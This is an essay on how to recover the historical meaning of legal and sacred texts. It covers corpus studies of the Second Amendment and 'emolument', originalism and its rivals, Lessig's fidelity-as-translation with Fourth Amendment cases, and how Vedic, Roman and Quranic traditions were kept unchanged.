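Here pₒ is the share of lines on which the coders agreed, and pₑ is the share expected if each had assigned labels at random in the proportions they actually used. Phillips and Blackman report only raw agreement, but their percentages are enough to calculate kappa. For "bear arms", chance would give 83% agreement, so kappa is about 0.59. For "keep arms", the first two coders agreed on only 85% of the lines, but chance would give 39%, so kappa is higher, at about 0.75.

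The main finding still holds after this correction. Given their totals, the two coders must have agreed that at least 88 of the 100 lines were military. They were less consistent about the few exceptions, which are the lines that matter most to anyone defending Scalia's reading.

Reading and classifying uses by hand is slow. Phillips and Blackman's coders read about 127,000 words. *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation* (Calvert, 2024) reports that John Bush, a federal appeals judge, has suggested that AI could review the results and compile the statistics, "if the AI could be trusted". A program could process every use instead of a sample, but someone would still have to choose the categories and check whether it had interpreted old phrases in a modern sense.

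### Reading the neighboring words

Words that often appear near a phrase are further evidence of its meaning. Apart from common words such as "to" and "the", the word most often found near "bear arms" was "against", which may have misled Scalia. But "against" followed the phrase in only 9% of Phillips and Blackman's sample, while about 90% of the uses were military, so the phrase clearly could have a military meaning without it.

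Goldfarb grouped his lines by recurring patterns. Writers described men as able to bear arms, compelled to bear arms, exempt from bearing arms or "scrupulous of bearing arms" on religious grounds. In all, 121 lines concerned a duty to bear arms or an exemption from it. A Connecticut law, for example, required males from sixteen to fifty to "bear arms" and attend musters.

He then looked at laws that required people to take guns to church. These laws used "bring" or "carry", although "bear arms" would have been a natural choice if it had been the ordinary phrase for carrying a weapon. A Georgia law of 1770 used both expressions, ordering every white man "liable to bear arms" in the militia to "carry with him a gun" or a pair of pistols. The drafters evidently distinguished serving in the militia from carrying a gun to church.

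### Why similar counts led to different conclusions

Baron considers the numbers proof that Scalia was wrong about "bear arms". Phillips and Blackman agree that he was wrong about the phrase, and in a mock report card they give him a D for it and Stevens a B+. But their best reading of the whole clause, on linguistic evidence alone, is that it covered both a collective and an individual right.

Phillips and Blackman reach this result partly by looking at a narrower context. In the 46 uses where "right" appeared within six words of "arms", no sense had a majority. The coders marked 35% to 39% as military, 24% to 37% as individual and 24% to 28% as both. They consider this arguably the most relevant evidence, because the amendment is about a right. But with only 46 uses, reclassifying two would change a share by more than four points.

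Individuals kept the weapons in about three-quarters of the 39 relevant "keep arms" lines, but usually for use in the militia. Only 15% to 26% described keeping arms for personal use. Stevens had treated "keep and bear arms" as a single right, and Phillips and Blackman give him an F on this point. "Keep and bear" occurs only twice in the corpus before 1789, so it was not an established phrase like "cease and desist".

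Phillips and Blackman let each part of the clause influence how they read the others, so the uncertainty about "keep" and "right" affects the whole clause. They reject simply adding up the most common sense of each part, which would make the clause protect a collective right, because a phrase can mean something different from the sum of its parts. They cannot determine from a corpus how much weight each part deserves.

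Other defenders of *Heller* distinguish a military setting from a military meaning. According to a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, many of the military examples would make equal sense if "bear arms" meant carrying or using a gun as soldiers typically do. A general who counts the men "able to bear arms" could mean men able to serve or men able to carry and use a gun. Goldfarb replies that he judged what the writers meant as well as where the phrase appeared. An exemption from "bearing arms" released a man from musters and fighting as well as from carrying a musket. This reply is persuasive for the exemptions, but less so for examples about who was fit enough to fight.

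The dispute also concerns the rest of the sentence. Duke Center for Firearms Law's *Heller Survives the Corpus* (2021) defends Scalia's view that "the right of the people" refers to individuals, because the First and Fourth Amendments use the same words for individual rights. Examples from sermons and letters do little to answer an argument based on the Constitution's own wording. *Heller* allowed judges to consult the opening words about the militia if the rest of the amendment was ambiguous, so Goldfarb needs to show only that it was ambiguous, not that the right was purely military.

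### Emolument

The Constitution forbids federal officers to accept an "Emolument" from a foreign state without Congress's consent. When opponents of President Trump sued over his businesses' dealings with foreign governments, the Justice Department argued that the word covered only payments connected with an office, while the plaintiffs said it covered profit of any kind.

The word "emolument" is nearly dead. Few people today have an opinion about it, so a familiar modern meaning is unlikely to mislead them when they read old texts. Cunningham and Egbert (2020), in *Using Empirical Data to Investigate the Original Meaning of "Emolument"*, found only four uses since 1990 in a corpus of more than 400 million words.

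Cunningham and Egbert's argument depends on how writers modified the word "emolument". People say "plastic fork" but rarely "metal fork", because they assume forks are metal. If "emolument" had meant official pay, "official emolument" would have been just as redundant. Yet writers did distinguish official from private emoluments, and they modified the word about twice as often as the average noun, according to *Emoluments & Corpus Linguistics*, a post on a linguists' mailing list. Cunningham and Egbert concluded that it was a general term. In 2019 a federal district court likewise read it as "any profit, gain or advantage", and the pair filed their findings in the appeal without supporting either side.

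Phillips and Sara White, however, had earlier used corpus linguistics on the same word and found that readers would most likely have understood the narrow sense in two of the three clauses that use it. Drakeman points out that both teams stressed that the method was reliable and that others could reproduce the results. The teams disagree partly over which question to ask. The fork argument is good evidence that "emolument" could refer to private profit, but readers may still have thought of the narrow sense when they saw the word in a clause about an officer's pay.

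### The commonest sense

Many corpus studies assume that the most frequent sense of a word is the one the law adopted. Ethan Herenstein, whom Drakeman quotes, objects that a sense may be frequent for reasons that have "little to do with the ordinary meaning" of a word. People in the founding era often wrote about wars and militias, so a military sense of "bear arms" would be common in the records even if people readily used the phrase for other kinds of carrying. Scalia made a similar point in *Heller*, and Smith and Peterson stress in *Big Data Comes for Textualism* (2022) that the Court had already rejected an argument based on counting uses. Baron answers that the Court is inconsistent, since in 2012 it gave "interpreter" its most common meaning, someone who translates speech.

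Mouritsen compares only uses in a similar context. His example is *Muscarello v. United States* (1998), in which police found a handgun locked in a drug dealer's glove compartment. A statute added five years to the prison sentence of anyone who "carries a firearm" during such a crime. The majority relied partly on the *Oxford English Dictionary*, which lists carrying by vehicle first, but it orders senses from oldest to newest. Mouritsen searched modern texts for sentences in which a person carried a gun, and in 90% to 95% of them the gun was on the person's body.

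This removes much of the distortion caused by unrelated topics, though it leaves fewer uses to count. Mouritsen also concedes that "I am carrying a firearm in my car" is perfectly good English. He describes a corpus as a source of evidence rather than a "black box" that gives certain answers. A judge still has to decide whether a criminal statute should cover the rarer sense.

### Whose English survived

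The corpus contains far more writing by prominent white men than by anyone else. Drakeman calculates that almost 30% of its words come from the papers of just six founders. The books and pamphlets don't fully correct this. Of the five longest works from the period in the Evans collection, only one was by an American, and another was a translation of the ancient historian Josephus. Matthew Jennejohn and colleagues found gender bias in the texts of the Corpus of Historical American English, which covers later periods.

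Phillips and Blackman accept that the corpus is skewed. They reply that this matters only if other groups understood the words differently, and that every historian who works from written records has the same problem. Researchers can also search the three parts of the corpus separately, which shows whether lawyers and pamphleteers used the words differently but can't recover the usage of people who left little writing.

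Regional differences mattered in at least one early case. In 1794 Congress debated whether a tax on owning carriages was an "excise", which the Constitution treats differently from a direct tax. James Madison of Virginia thought an excise applied only to the sale of goods. Fisher Ames of Massachusetts replied that people in his state had long called this kind of tax an excise. When the dispute reached the Supreme Court, Justice Paterson found strong evidence for both usages and turned to what the framers had intended. If a corpus contained more writing by Virginians than by New Englanders, a simple count might have made one meaning look settled when the country was divided over it.

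Counting readers instead of writers would raise further problems. A Boston book typically sold about 500 copies in this period, while printers produced more than 60,000 almanacs a year. Drakeman asks whether one use in an almanac should therefore count far more than one in a book, let alone one in a private letter.

### Drakeman's coin toss

Drakeman divides the method into four steps: building a representative corpus, searching it properly, assigning the right senses and drawing the right conclusion. Suppose each has an 85% chance of being right. The chance that all four are right is

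0.85⁴ ≈ 0.52

This is hardly better than a coin toss. If one step has only a 50% chance, the total falls to about 31%.

However, 52% is the chance of making no mistakes, which is different from the chance of getting the right answer. When there are only two possible answers, a flawed study may still arrive at the right one. If a mistake at any step merely made the result random, the chance of a correct answer would be

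0.52 + (0.48 × 0.5) = 0.76

Drakeman acknowledges that the odds depend on whether an early error is fatal or can be corrected later. A bias that always favored one side could also make the method worse than a coin toss. Studies of "bear arms" that used different searches and coders agree, so a large counting error is unlikely, but they all depend on much the same surviving texts. The researchers disagree about the last step, which is inferring the meaning of the amendment from the count.

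### Checking the method against living readers

Kevin Tobia tested the method on modern English, where researchers can ask people what they understand words to mean. In experiments published in 2020, some participants judged whether things such as cars, bicycles and airplanes were vehicles, while others judged from a dictionary definition or from examples of usage in a corpus. Neither source reliably matched people's judgments without them. Tobia warned against assuming that a word excludes something because no text in the corpus uses the word for it. Writers seldom call an airplane a vehicle, for example, though most people would agree that it is one.

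Advocates of corpus methods reply in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Corpus Linguistics v. LLM AIs* that such surveys are not "ground truth" about ordinary meaning either. They also criticize researchers who asked a GPT model the same questions about vehicles and reworded them until some of its answers resembled Tobia's results. Critics can inspect the corpus lines behind a conclusion, but it is nearly impossible to tell which texts produced a model's answer. Still, the reply does not answer Tobia's warning about missing uses, and nobody can survey the readers of 1791 to find out how often that warning applies to them.

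### What a count can settle

A single clear example is enough to prove that a sense existed. An absence is harder to prove. If a sense accounts for a share s of all uses, the chance of missing it in n independent examples is (1 − s)ⁿ. Setting this at 5% gives the rule of thumb

s ≈ 3/n

Phillips and Blackman's coders found no case among the 39 relevant "keep arms" lines in which the government stored weapons for people's private use. By the rule of three, that sense probably made up less than about 8% (3/39) of such uses. The true limit is less certain because the surviving texts are not a random sample of what people wrote.

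Counts can also refute specific claims about usage, such as Scalia's about "against" or Stevens's assumption that "keep and bear arms" was one fixed expression. But they cannot show which of two senses was meant when both were in use, or how far a right extends once its meaning is known. If "bear arms" meant serving in the militia, a judge would still have to decide what the right protects now that most Americans no longer serve in one.

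## Which period's language should govern, and how to translate between periods

A judge who knows what a phrase meant in 1791 and what it means today still has to decide which meaning to apply. The US Supreme Court usually looks for the older one. *Two Ways to Be Bound* (Duke, 2026) describes originalism, the family of theories that hold judges to a text's original meaning, as the Court's main vocabulary for interpreting the Constitution. But people who agree that ratification fixed the meaning still disagree about what counts as evidence of it.

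### Meaning fixed at adoption

Solum's fixation thesis is that a constitutional provision gets its meaning when people write and ratify it, and that later changes in the language don't affect that meaning, just as they don't change what the thirteenth-century letter meant to its first readers. An interpreter would therefore read the Fourth Amendment in the English of 1791 and the Fourteenth in the English of 1868.

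The fixation thesis is a claim about the past, and someone could accept it without thinking that judges should follow the original meaning. Originalists therefore add the constraint thesis, that the original meaning should bind judges today. *A Deeper Originalism* describes both ideas as widely accepted among originalists. The constraint thesis needs a political argument as well as a linguistic one, and Justice Barrett gave a political argument in *United States v. Rahimi* (2024). She reasoned that the text is law because it was ratified democratically. If judges followed later usage, the law could change without anyone voting on it.

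McGinnis and Rappaport would also freeze the rules that lawyers used to interpret texts at the time. Under one old rule, for example, a preamble can clear up an ambiguity but can't override the plain words that follow it. This rule affects how much the Second Amendment's opening words about the militia matter. They argue that such rules settle many questions that ordinary language leaves open, according to the abstract of their forthcoming article, reprinted in Legal Theory Blog's *McGinnis & Rappaport on the Constitution's Own Interpretive Method* (2026). They would also use principles from historical sources, not modern values, to apply old common law rights to new circumstances.

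The abstract also reports historical support for a "51–49 rule", under which a judge must choose the better-supported reading even when the evidence is almost evenly divided. This is partly a response to critics such as Fallon (2021), who argues that original public meanings are rarely definite enough to settle disputed cases. The rule always produces an answer, but in the closest cases that answer will be wrong almost half the time, and one newly discovered document could reverse it.

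Originalists also disagree about whose understanding counts. Justice Alito imagines travelers in a colonial tavern reading the First Amendment in a newspaper, and doubts that they had read John Locke on church and state. In *Justice Alito on Originalism*, Somin (2026) objects that such readers might not understand technical terms such as "bill of attainder", and that their views offer less guidance on new technology. McGinnis and Rappaport likewise prefer a reader who knows the law. An interpreter fluent in the ordinary English of the period could therefore still misread a legal term.

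### Contemporary public meaning

Edward Foley, an election law scholar, proposes the opposite rule in his April 2026 essay *An actual alternative to originalism*. He argues that judges should apply a text's "contemporary public meaning", which is what an average member of the public understands its words to mean now. Schauer had already defended a similar idea, "public meaning now", in *Unoriginal Textualism* (2022). Foley would use the same kinds of evidence as originalists, such as dictionaries and newspapers, but from the present. Judges could also check their conclusions by asking living readers.

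Foley's main argument is about what makes a constitution law. He thinks originalists rely on the nineteenth-century philosopher John Austin, who held that law is the command of a sovereign. If the Constitution is a command that the people gave at ratification, it makes sense to ask what the command meant then. Foley prefers the theory of the twentieth-century philosopher H. L. A. Hart, in which a legal system depends on people's continuing acceptance of an ultimate rule for identifying the law. The ratifying conventions had no authority under the Articles of Confederation, the law they replaced, so in Foley's view the Constitution is law because Americans still accept it. He argues that they accept the text as they themselves understand it.

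The last step is doubtful. People can accept an old text as law and also accept that experts should read it historically, just as heirs can accept a will without thinking that their own understanding of it decides who inherits. William Baude and Stephen Sachs use Hart's theory to defend originalism, arguing that American legal practice already treats the founders' law as binding. Neibart (2026) points out the risk that, under such a defense, originalism would stop being the law if people stopped accepting it. Hart's theory therefore makes the choice between the two rules depend on current practice.

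In *The Modernist Case for Originalism*, a reply published in October, Chambers (2026) calls Foley's position a more coherent opposition to originalism because it uses the same positivist logic, that law is something people have made. The two sides agree that the text binds judges but disagree about which public gives it meaning.

Foley also argues from democracy. He writes that a constitution each generation must read as its ancestors did becomes "the rule of ancestors over the present generation", and the US Constitution is unusually hard to amend. Women, enslaved people and many poor men had no vote when the founders adopted it. His example is the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of "equal protection". In 1868 it did not require equal voting rights, but the public now understands it much more broadly.

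This argument is strongest for phrases that the public has debated. Americans argued about equality for more than a century, and the broader understanding is in some sense their decision. But nobody decided that "domestic violence" should stop meaning insurrection, and letting the president send troops over family assaults because the phrase changed meaning would not make the country more democratic. Foley could reply that a present-day reader would work out the old sense from the surrounding words, but that reader would then be relying on the English of 1787.

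Foley expects the two rules to agree in many cases, and he thinks courts should defer to the legislature when the contemporary meaning is unclear. But his rule requires an interpreter whose language changes with the public's, so a model frozen at the founding would become less suitable every year.

### Lessig's steps

In *Fidelity in Translation* (1993), the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig argues that a faithful judge may have to read the same words differently to preserve their original meaning. He treats meaning as a function of both text and context, so repeating an old reading in a new context can produce a different meaning. He compares this kind of rereading to translating a text into another language, and examines ten changes of reading that followed no change in the text.

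Balkin (2020), in *Translating the Constitution*, quotes the short version from Lessig's 2019 book *Fidelity and Constraint*. The translator first understands the text in its original context, then carries that meaning into the present one. The second step includes several different tasks, so it helps to break the process into four:

1. Read the text as its first readers did, including what they expected it to accomplish. This requires knowledge of the past.
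2. Identify what those readers took for granted and find out which assumptions have failed. This requires knowledge of both periods.
3. Choose the present reading that comes closest to preserving the first meaning. This mostly requires knowledge of the present.
4. Decide whether a court may properly make the change. This requires knowledge of what courts can do and what the public will accept from them.

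Some of the assumptions in step 2 concern facts, such as what technology can do, and others concern ideas. Lessig calls the failure of an underlying idea an "Erie-effect", after a 1938 case in which the Supreme Court gave up the belief that federal judges could discover a general common law independent of any state's authority.

Lessig calls the limit in step 4 fidelity to role. Brandwein (2019), in *The Incompleteness of Fidelity Theory*, describes it as preserving the courts' institutional capacity. In Lessig's account, the early twentieth-century Court invented limits on federal power that the text doesn't contain, to preserve the founders' division of power between the states and the national government. It abandoned those limits during the New Deal, when enforcing them conflicted with its role as a court of law. Lessig (2016) compares interpreters to the frog in the video game *Frogger*,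 which crosses a river by jumping onto passing logs. Judges can make only the moves their circumstances offer, and have little influence over what those moves are.

### The Fourth Amendment, from trespass to wiretaps

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches and seizures of "persons, houses, papers, and effects". In 1791 an officer who wanted to see someone's private papers generally had to enter the house and take them. A rule against physical intrusion therefore protected most of what people kept private, so courts had little reason to ask whether the amendment protected property or privacy.

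After the telephone came into use, courts had to decide whether wiretapping was a "search" under the Fourth Amendment. In *Olmstead v. United States* (1928), federal agents had listened for months to the calls of a Seattle bootlegging business by attaching wires to telephone lines outside the suspects' property. Chief Justice Taft, writing for a 5–4 majority, found no search because the agents had not entered any house or taken any physical object. Justice Brandeis argued in dissent that the amendment protected a "right to be let alone" against unjustified intrusions on privacy, "whatever the means employed".

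Lessig uses this dissent as his model of translation in *Reading the Constitution in Cyberspace*. Brandeis looked past the particular searches the framers had in mind and identified the value they were protecting (step 1). He saw that officers no longer had to enter a house to learn what people said inside it (step 2), and he chose a reading that covered wiretaps (step 3). Taft kept the old reading, which now gave people less protection than it had in 1791.

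The Court moved close to Brandeis's view in *Katz v. United States* (1967), after FBI agents recorded a man's calls with a device on the outside of a public telephone booth. It said the Fourth Amendment "protects people, not places". Under the test that developed from *Katz*, the government conducts a search when it intrudes on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), which concerned a heat-sensing camera pointed at a house, the Court said it was preserving the "degree of privacy against government that existed when the Fourth Amendment was adopted".

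*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) dealt with a failed assumption that the cost of surveillance would limit its use. Police had long been free to follow a suspect in public, but doing so for weeks was expensive and therefore rare. In *Carpenter*, investigators obtained phone company records covering 127 days of one man's movements. The Court held that getting such records was a search, even though the phone company owned them.

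### Three readings of a Google search

*Chatrie v. United States* (2026) took this further. In 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Virginia, and the police had no suspect. They obtained a warrant ordering Google to identify phones within 150 meters of the building around the time of the robbery. Google reported 19 devices without naming their owners. The police narrowed the list to nine and then to three, one of which belonged to Okello Chatrie. On June 29, 2026, the Court held that the police had conducted a search when they obtained his location data, even though the data covered only two hours and he had agreed to let Google collect it. The Court left a lower court to decide whether the warrant made the search reasonable.

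Justice Kagan, writing for five justices, relied on the amendment's purpose. She ended with Brandeis's dissent and wrote that an existing principle covered Google's new database.

Justice Gorsuch reached the same result from the original sense of one word. He argued that in 1791 "effects" meant almost any kind of personal property. Chatrie could edit, export or delete his location history, and Virginia law treats computer data as property, so Gorsuch counted it among Chatrie's effects. He reasoned that a term with a fixed meaning can apply to things its drafters could not have imagined, such as an electronic diary. Because only the word's applications change, his approach does not require translating a purpose between periods.

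Justice Alito, in a part of his dissent that no other justice joined, argued that the amendment, as Americans understood it for its first century, would not have covered this case. Courts did not then regard an order to produce documents as a search. He compared Google to a travel agency that keeps records of a customer's trips, which a grand jury could have demanded without searching the customer. Gorsuch and Alito both looked to the past but disagreed, partly because Gorsuch asked what the words meant and Alito asked what the amendment had covered in legal practice.

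Orin Kerr's theory of the Fourth Amendment resembles Lessig's but works in both directions. In a 2011 article, he argued that courts practice "equilibrium-adjustment", in which judges tighten the rules on police when a new tool gives police much more power and loosen them when it helps criminals escape. For example, cars made it easy to move illegal goods out of reach, and in 1925 the Supreme Court let police search a car without a warrant if they had probable cause. Kerr measures change against an imaginary starting point at which neither side has any special tools. A judge who follows him therefore needs to know less about the language of 1791 than one who follows Lessig, but at least as much about present-day policing.

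Both theories depend on which features of the past the judge preserves. Gorsuch asked why two hours of digital tracking should be a search when an officer could have followed Chatrie for two hours without conducting one. If the baseline is what an officer could learn by following a known person for an afternoon, nothing important has changed. But Kagan stressed the power to look back at anyone's movements, and no officer in 1791 could find out weeks later who had been near a building. The historical facts are the same in both comparisons, so a judge can't choose between them on historical knowledge alone.

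### Does translation constrain judges?

The legal historian Michael Klarman attacked theories like Lessig's in his 1997 article "Antifidelity". He asked why people today owe the framers any fidelity, given how many people they excluded from politics and how different the framers' world was. Foley's argument from democracy starts from the same complaint, but Foley still treats the text as binding.

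Klarman also doubted that translation limits what judges can do, because a translator has to decide which changes count. Between 1791 and 1928, telephones arrived, as did professional police forces and criminal businesses that coordinated by telephone. A translator who considers only the threat to privacy will agree with Brandeis, while one who also considers the threat from organized crime may agree with Taft. If the translator updates everything, including the framers' values, the imagined framers become people of the present and there is no reason to consult them.

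Lessig's examples lend this objection some support. Balkin reports that Lessig treats both the Court's early twentieth-century protection of business from regulation and its later protection of contraception as translations. Balkin finds it unclear why the business decisions qualify. If translation can be used to justify so many different decisions after the fact, it may do little to guide the next one.

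Still, translation requires a judge to name an old assumption and show that it has failed, and critics can check both claims. Brandeis's claim about telephones, for example, was plainly true. Translation constrains judges less when the change is in legal opinion, because judges help to form that opinion and could cite their own influence as a reason to change the law.

Klarman's broader question about fidelity is a serious one for citizens deciding whether to replace their constitution. But if an interpreter they had appointed to apply the constitution decided that the text deserved no fidelity, it would be taking a power nobody had given it.

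### Translation or amendment

Many originalists think translation lets judges amend the Constitution. *Translation Without Fidelity* (Treanor 1998) quotes the legal scholar Richard Epstein, who wanted "careful readings of text" in place of theories about context and changed circumstances. Treanor found this ironic because he thought Epstein's reading of the clause on taking private property came closer than any other to anticipating Lessig's method. Balkin, who is more sympathetic to Lessig, also says Lessig is no textualist. One passage of *Fidelity and Constraint* even calls the practice "Fidelity by Ignoring the Text". Balkin thinks Lessig preserves the framers' purposes, stated quite abstractly, and that the word "meaning" obscures this.

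Lessig's best reply is that keeping an old reading can also change the law without a vote. After *Olmstead*, the government could listen to conversations in people's homes without a warrant, even though no one had amended the Fourth Amendment to allow it.

This reply is persuasive for "unreasonable searches" but much less so for "twenty dollars", where a judge who translated the clause to adjust for inflation would be replacing a number in the text. Balkin's own theory avoids the problem by distinguishing rules from standards. Judges must follow a rule if the drafters chose one, but if the drafters chose a standard such as "unreasonable", judges may consider new circumstances without departing from the text. The Fourth Amendment is therefore an unusually favorable case for translation, since judges already have to consider the circumstances to decide whether a search is unreasonable.

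Thapar and Masterman give translation a similarly limited role. In their review of Lessig's book, they consider translation as a guide for the "construction zone", where the text alone doesn't settle how a court should decide. On that view, a judge would first work out what the text means and turn to its purpose only if the meaning didn't settle the case.

### When the whole framework has changed

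The historian Jonathan Gienapp argues that originalists should first ask what the founders thought a constitution was, and only then what the Constitution's words meant. In *Written Constitutionalism, Past and Present*, Gienapp (2021) says that nearly all originalists assume the Constitution was simply the written text. Many people in the founding era had grown up under a British constitution that no single document contained. In 1774 the Continental Congress based the colonists' rights on the laws of nature and the English constitution as well as on their written charters.

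Someone with this background might see the First Amendment as recognizing a freedom of speech that already existed and already had limits. A modern reader who looked up every word correctly could still think that the amendment had created the right. Gienapp objects that words get their meaning from a network of beliefs, so translating them one at a time, with dictionaries or word counts, leaves out much of what the founders understood.

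Some originalists have replied by disputing the history. *Answering the Latest Anti-Originalism Narrative*, an essay that Law & Liberty published in 2025, argues that originalism is very old and that the founders expected people to read the Constitution this way. Other originalists can accept much of the history and treat it as further evidence of meaning. Solum already recommends searching corpora, studying the records of the drafting and ratification, and immersion, which means reading widely in the period until its ways of thinking become familiar. If historians like Gienapp can recover the founders' assumptions, lawyers can in principle do so too, though the work is much harder than looking up a word.

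The second reply answers the claim that recovery is impossible, but it gives up much of originalism's promise of simple and predictable answers. It also leaves open what to do if the founders disagreed about what a constitution was. In earlier work, Gienapp traces how Americans settled some of their basic assumptions about constitutions only in the decade after ratification, so an interpreter frozen in 1787 and one frozen in 1800 might reach different readings even if no word had changed meaning.

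His objection also shows why Lessig's second step is the hardest for an interpreter limited to knowledge of one period. People rarely write down what they take for granted. A model frozen in 1791 would reflect the assumption that officers have to enter a house to search it, but nothing would prompt it to state that assumption until a user described telephones. Present-day text would teach a model about telephones, but might not teach it that the founders made this assumption.

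## Languages kept unchanged for scripture and law

Some communities have avoided translating an old text by teaching each generation its language. They have to preserve the sounds or letters, the grammar, and an understanding of what the words meant. Pupils can learn sounds by repetition and grammar from rules, and a teacher can check both, but understanding is harder to check. People have gone on reciting and copying words correctly for centuries after they stopped being sure what some of them meant.

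### Reciting the Vedas

The Rigveda, the oldest of the ancient Hindu scriptures called the Vedas, is a collection of 1,028 hymns in an early form of Sanskrit. Staal (1986), in *The Fidelity of Oral Tradition and the Origins of Science*, dates the hymns to around 1500 BC, give or take a few centuries, and thinks the text was fixed by about 1200 BC. Brahmins, the priestly class, have handed it down from memory ever since. The scripts that Indians came to use arrived many centuries later, and brahmins considered their traditions too pure to write down. One old rule forbids a pupil to recite the Veda after seeing blood or after writing.

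Brahmins guarded against mistakes by learning the hymns in several different orders. In ordinary recitation the words run together, and their sounds often change where they meet, much as "a" becomes "an" before "apple". *Ehi* ("come") and *atra* ("here"), for example, become *ehyatra*. Around 1000 BC teachers added a version that separates the words, and later they added patterns that repeat and reverse them. With numbers standing for words, the patterns begin like this:

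| Pattern | Order of the words |
|---|---|
| Pada (word by word) | 1 / 2 / 3 / 4 / 5 |
| Krama | 12 / 23 / 34 / 45 |
| Jata | 122112 / 233223 / 344334 |
| Ghana | 1221123321123 / 2332234432234 |

A reciter who forgets word 3 in the word-by-word version leaves no sign of it. In the krama pattern, each pair starts with the word that ended the pair before, so a missing pair breaks the chain. To lose word 3 unnoticed, a reciter would have to forget both pairs that contain it, 2-3 and 3-4, and then invent the pair 2-4. In the ghana pattern, a word in the middle of a passage appears thirteen times. Reversing the words also creates new sound changes, so the reciter has to join each word correctly to different neighbors.

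Staal reports that the Vedic recitations vary less than the much later manuscripts do. The Sanskritist Michael Witzel, quoted in *Frits Staal on the sameness of Vedic recitation* (Allen 2024), calls the result "something like a tape-recording" that preserves even the musical accent of the old language. Good memory alone doesn't explain this, because bards also performed the Indian epics from memory, but they expanded the stories to please their listeners, and the wording changed a great deal.

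Brahmins had no comparable method for preserving the meaning. Pupils started at six or seven and needed at least five years to learn the Rigveda with its patterns. They understood none of it at that stage, and most never went on to advanced study. Staal explains that the hymns were for use in ritual, where their sounds mattered rather than their meaning. Reciting them privately also earned religious merit, and *Svadhyaya*, an article on the practice, credits this with preserving the Veda independently of the sacrifices.

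Some of the meaning depended on gestures that the words did not record. One verse dismisses the chants of rival priests as "thus", and Staal suggests that the poet may have turned a thumb down while saying it. An early ritual manual tells the priest to carry a stick of firewood "at this height, then at this height, then at this". A student who knew every word would still need a teacher to point to the knee, the navel and the neck.

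### Panini's grammar and Kautsa's doubt

Panini's Sanskrit grammar consists of about 4,000 very short rules, which students learned by heart. Staal dates it to the sixth century BC, while Johannes Bronkhorst prefers the fourth in a chapter of Most, Schäfer and Söderblom Saarela's *Plurilingualism in Traditional Eurasian Scholarship* (2023). Panini described the speech of northwest India, and later writers treated his description as the standard for correct Sanskrit.

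To say "he plays with dice", for example, a speaker needs a form of *aksha* ("die") that means "with dice". One rule supplies the ending *-bhis*, another changes it to *-ais* after nouns of this type, and a third turns the final *s* into *r* before the next word, which gives *akshair divyati*. Anyone who follows these rules will produce the same form in any century. But the rules don't define *aksha*, and a writer can give an old word a new sense without breaking any of them.

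By about Panini's time, scholars no longer understood many words in the hymns. Yaska, who probably lived between the fourth and second centuries BC, wrote the *Nirukta* to explain them. In it he answers an earlier scholar, Kautsa, who had claimed that the Vedic mantras, the verses priests recite in rituals, have no meaning.

Kautsa argued that nobody may change the words of a mantra or their order, whereas people can rephrase an ordinary sentence. Some mantras also seemed absurd, such as one in which a priest tells an axe not to injure a tree while he strikes the tree with it. Others contradicted each other. In one there is only one god Rudra, and in another there are thousands. Nobody could explain some of the words.

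Yaska replied that the mantras mostly use the same words as everyday speech. He added that people also say a king has no enemies, without meaning it literally. As for the obscure words, he said it isn't the post's fault if a blind man doesn't see it. His first two replies are good evidence that the hymns once had a meaning. The third is weaker, because an interpreter gains little from knowing that a word has a meaning if no living reader can find it.

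Yaska tried to recover lost meanings by tracing words to verbs. For instance, he connected *prithivi* ("earth") with a word for spreading. The proposed meaning had to suit the verse, which ruled out some bad guesses. But if no regular derivation worked, he let interpreters rely on a single shared syllable or sound, and he told them never to give up without an explanation. This method always produces an answer, so interpreters get little warning when the answer is wrong. Bronkhorst, in *Semantic etymologizing and symbolic reference*, notes that modern scholars reject Yaska's approach.

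One later commentator took Kautsa to mean only that a mantra's meaning makes no difference to whether the ritual works. Another, Durga, said Yaska had invented Kautsa to exercise students' minds.

The brahmins' care over sounds still proved useful. In the nineteenth century, philologists compared the hymns with ancient Iranian and other related languages and could then explain words that had puzzled Indian commentators. This was possible only because reciters had kept the old forms instead of replacing them with words they understood.

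The Salii, priests of Mars, danced through Rome each year singing hymns in very old Latin. Quintilian, in *Institutio Oratoria* (translated 1920), wrote in the first century AD that the priests themselves scarcely understood the hymns, but that religion forbade changing them. He thought such language useless as a model for speakers, because speech that needs an interpreter is faulty. The scholar Aelius Stilo had written a commentary on the hymns around 100 BC, but his pupil Varro remarked that it skipped many of the obscure passages. Only fragments of the hymns survive.

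### Quranic Arabic

The Quran dates from the early seventh century, and Muslims regard its exact Arabic words as the speech of God. The caliph Uthman sent out a standard written text around 650. The script of the time left out short vowels and often wrote different consonants the same way, so readers also depended on reciters who had learned from earlier reciters. In the tenth century the scholar Ibn Mujahid selected seven accepted ways of reading the text, and the differences between them are mostly small.

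Arabic soon spread to millions of people who had not grown up speaking it, and scholars worried that these new speakers would corrupt it. Sibawayh, a Persian who died around 796, wrote the founding work of Arabic grammar. His teacher al-Khalil planned the first Arabic dictionary. They and their successors took their evidence from the Quran, from poetry older than Islam and from Bedouin tribes, whose speech they trusted more than that of townspeople.

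Even the earliest interpreters of the Quran did not know every word in it. According to a well-known tradition, the Prophet's cousin Ibn Abbas was unsure what the Quran meant by calling God the *fatir* of the heavens until he heard two Bedouins arguing over a well, and one said that he had "begun" it, using the same verb. The story may not be true, but dictionary makers did learn the meanings of words from Bedouin speech on a large scale. They could do so for only a few generations, because by about the tenth century many of them no longer considered even Bedouin speech reliable.

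The grammar that these scholars described is still the basis of formal written Arabic, while the spoken dialects have diverged from it. The linguist Charles Ferguson used Arabic as one of his main examples in "Diglossia" (1959), an article about communities that use two varieties of a language for different purposes. Arabic speakers grow up speaking a dialect and learn the formal variety at school, then use the formal one for sermons, news and most writing. Formal nouns have case endings that the dialects have lost. Common words can differ too, such as "nose", which is *anf* in formal Arabic and *manakhir* in Egypt.

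Readers schooled in formal Arabic can still misread words whose meanings have changed. In the Quran's story of Joseph, a *sayyara* finds him in a well. The word meant a party of travelers, but in modern Arabic it means a car. Nobody would be misled for long here, but nothing in the grammar shows that the word's meaning has changed.

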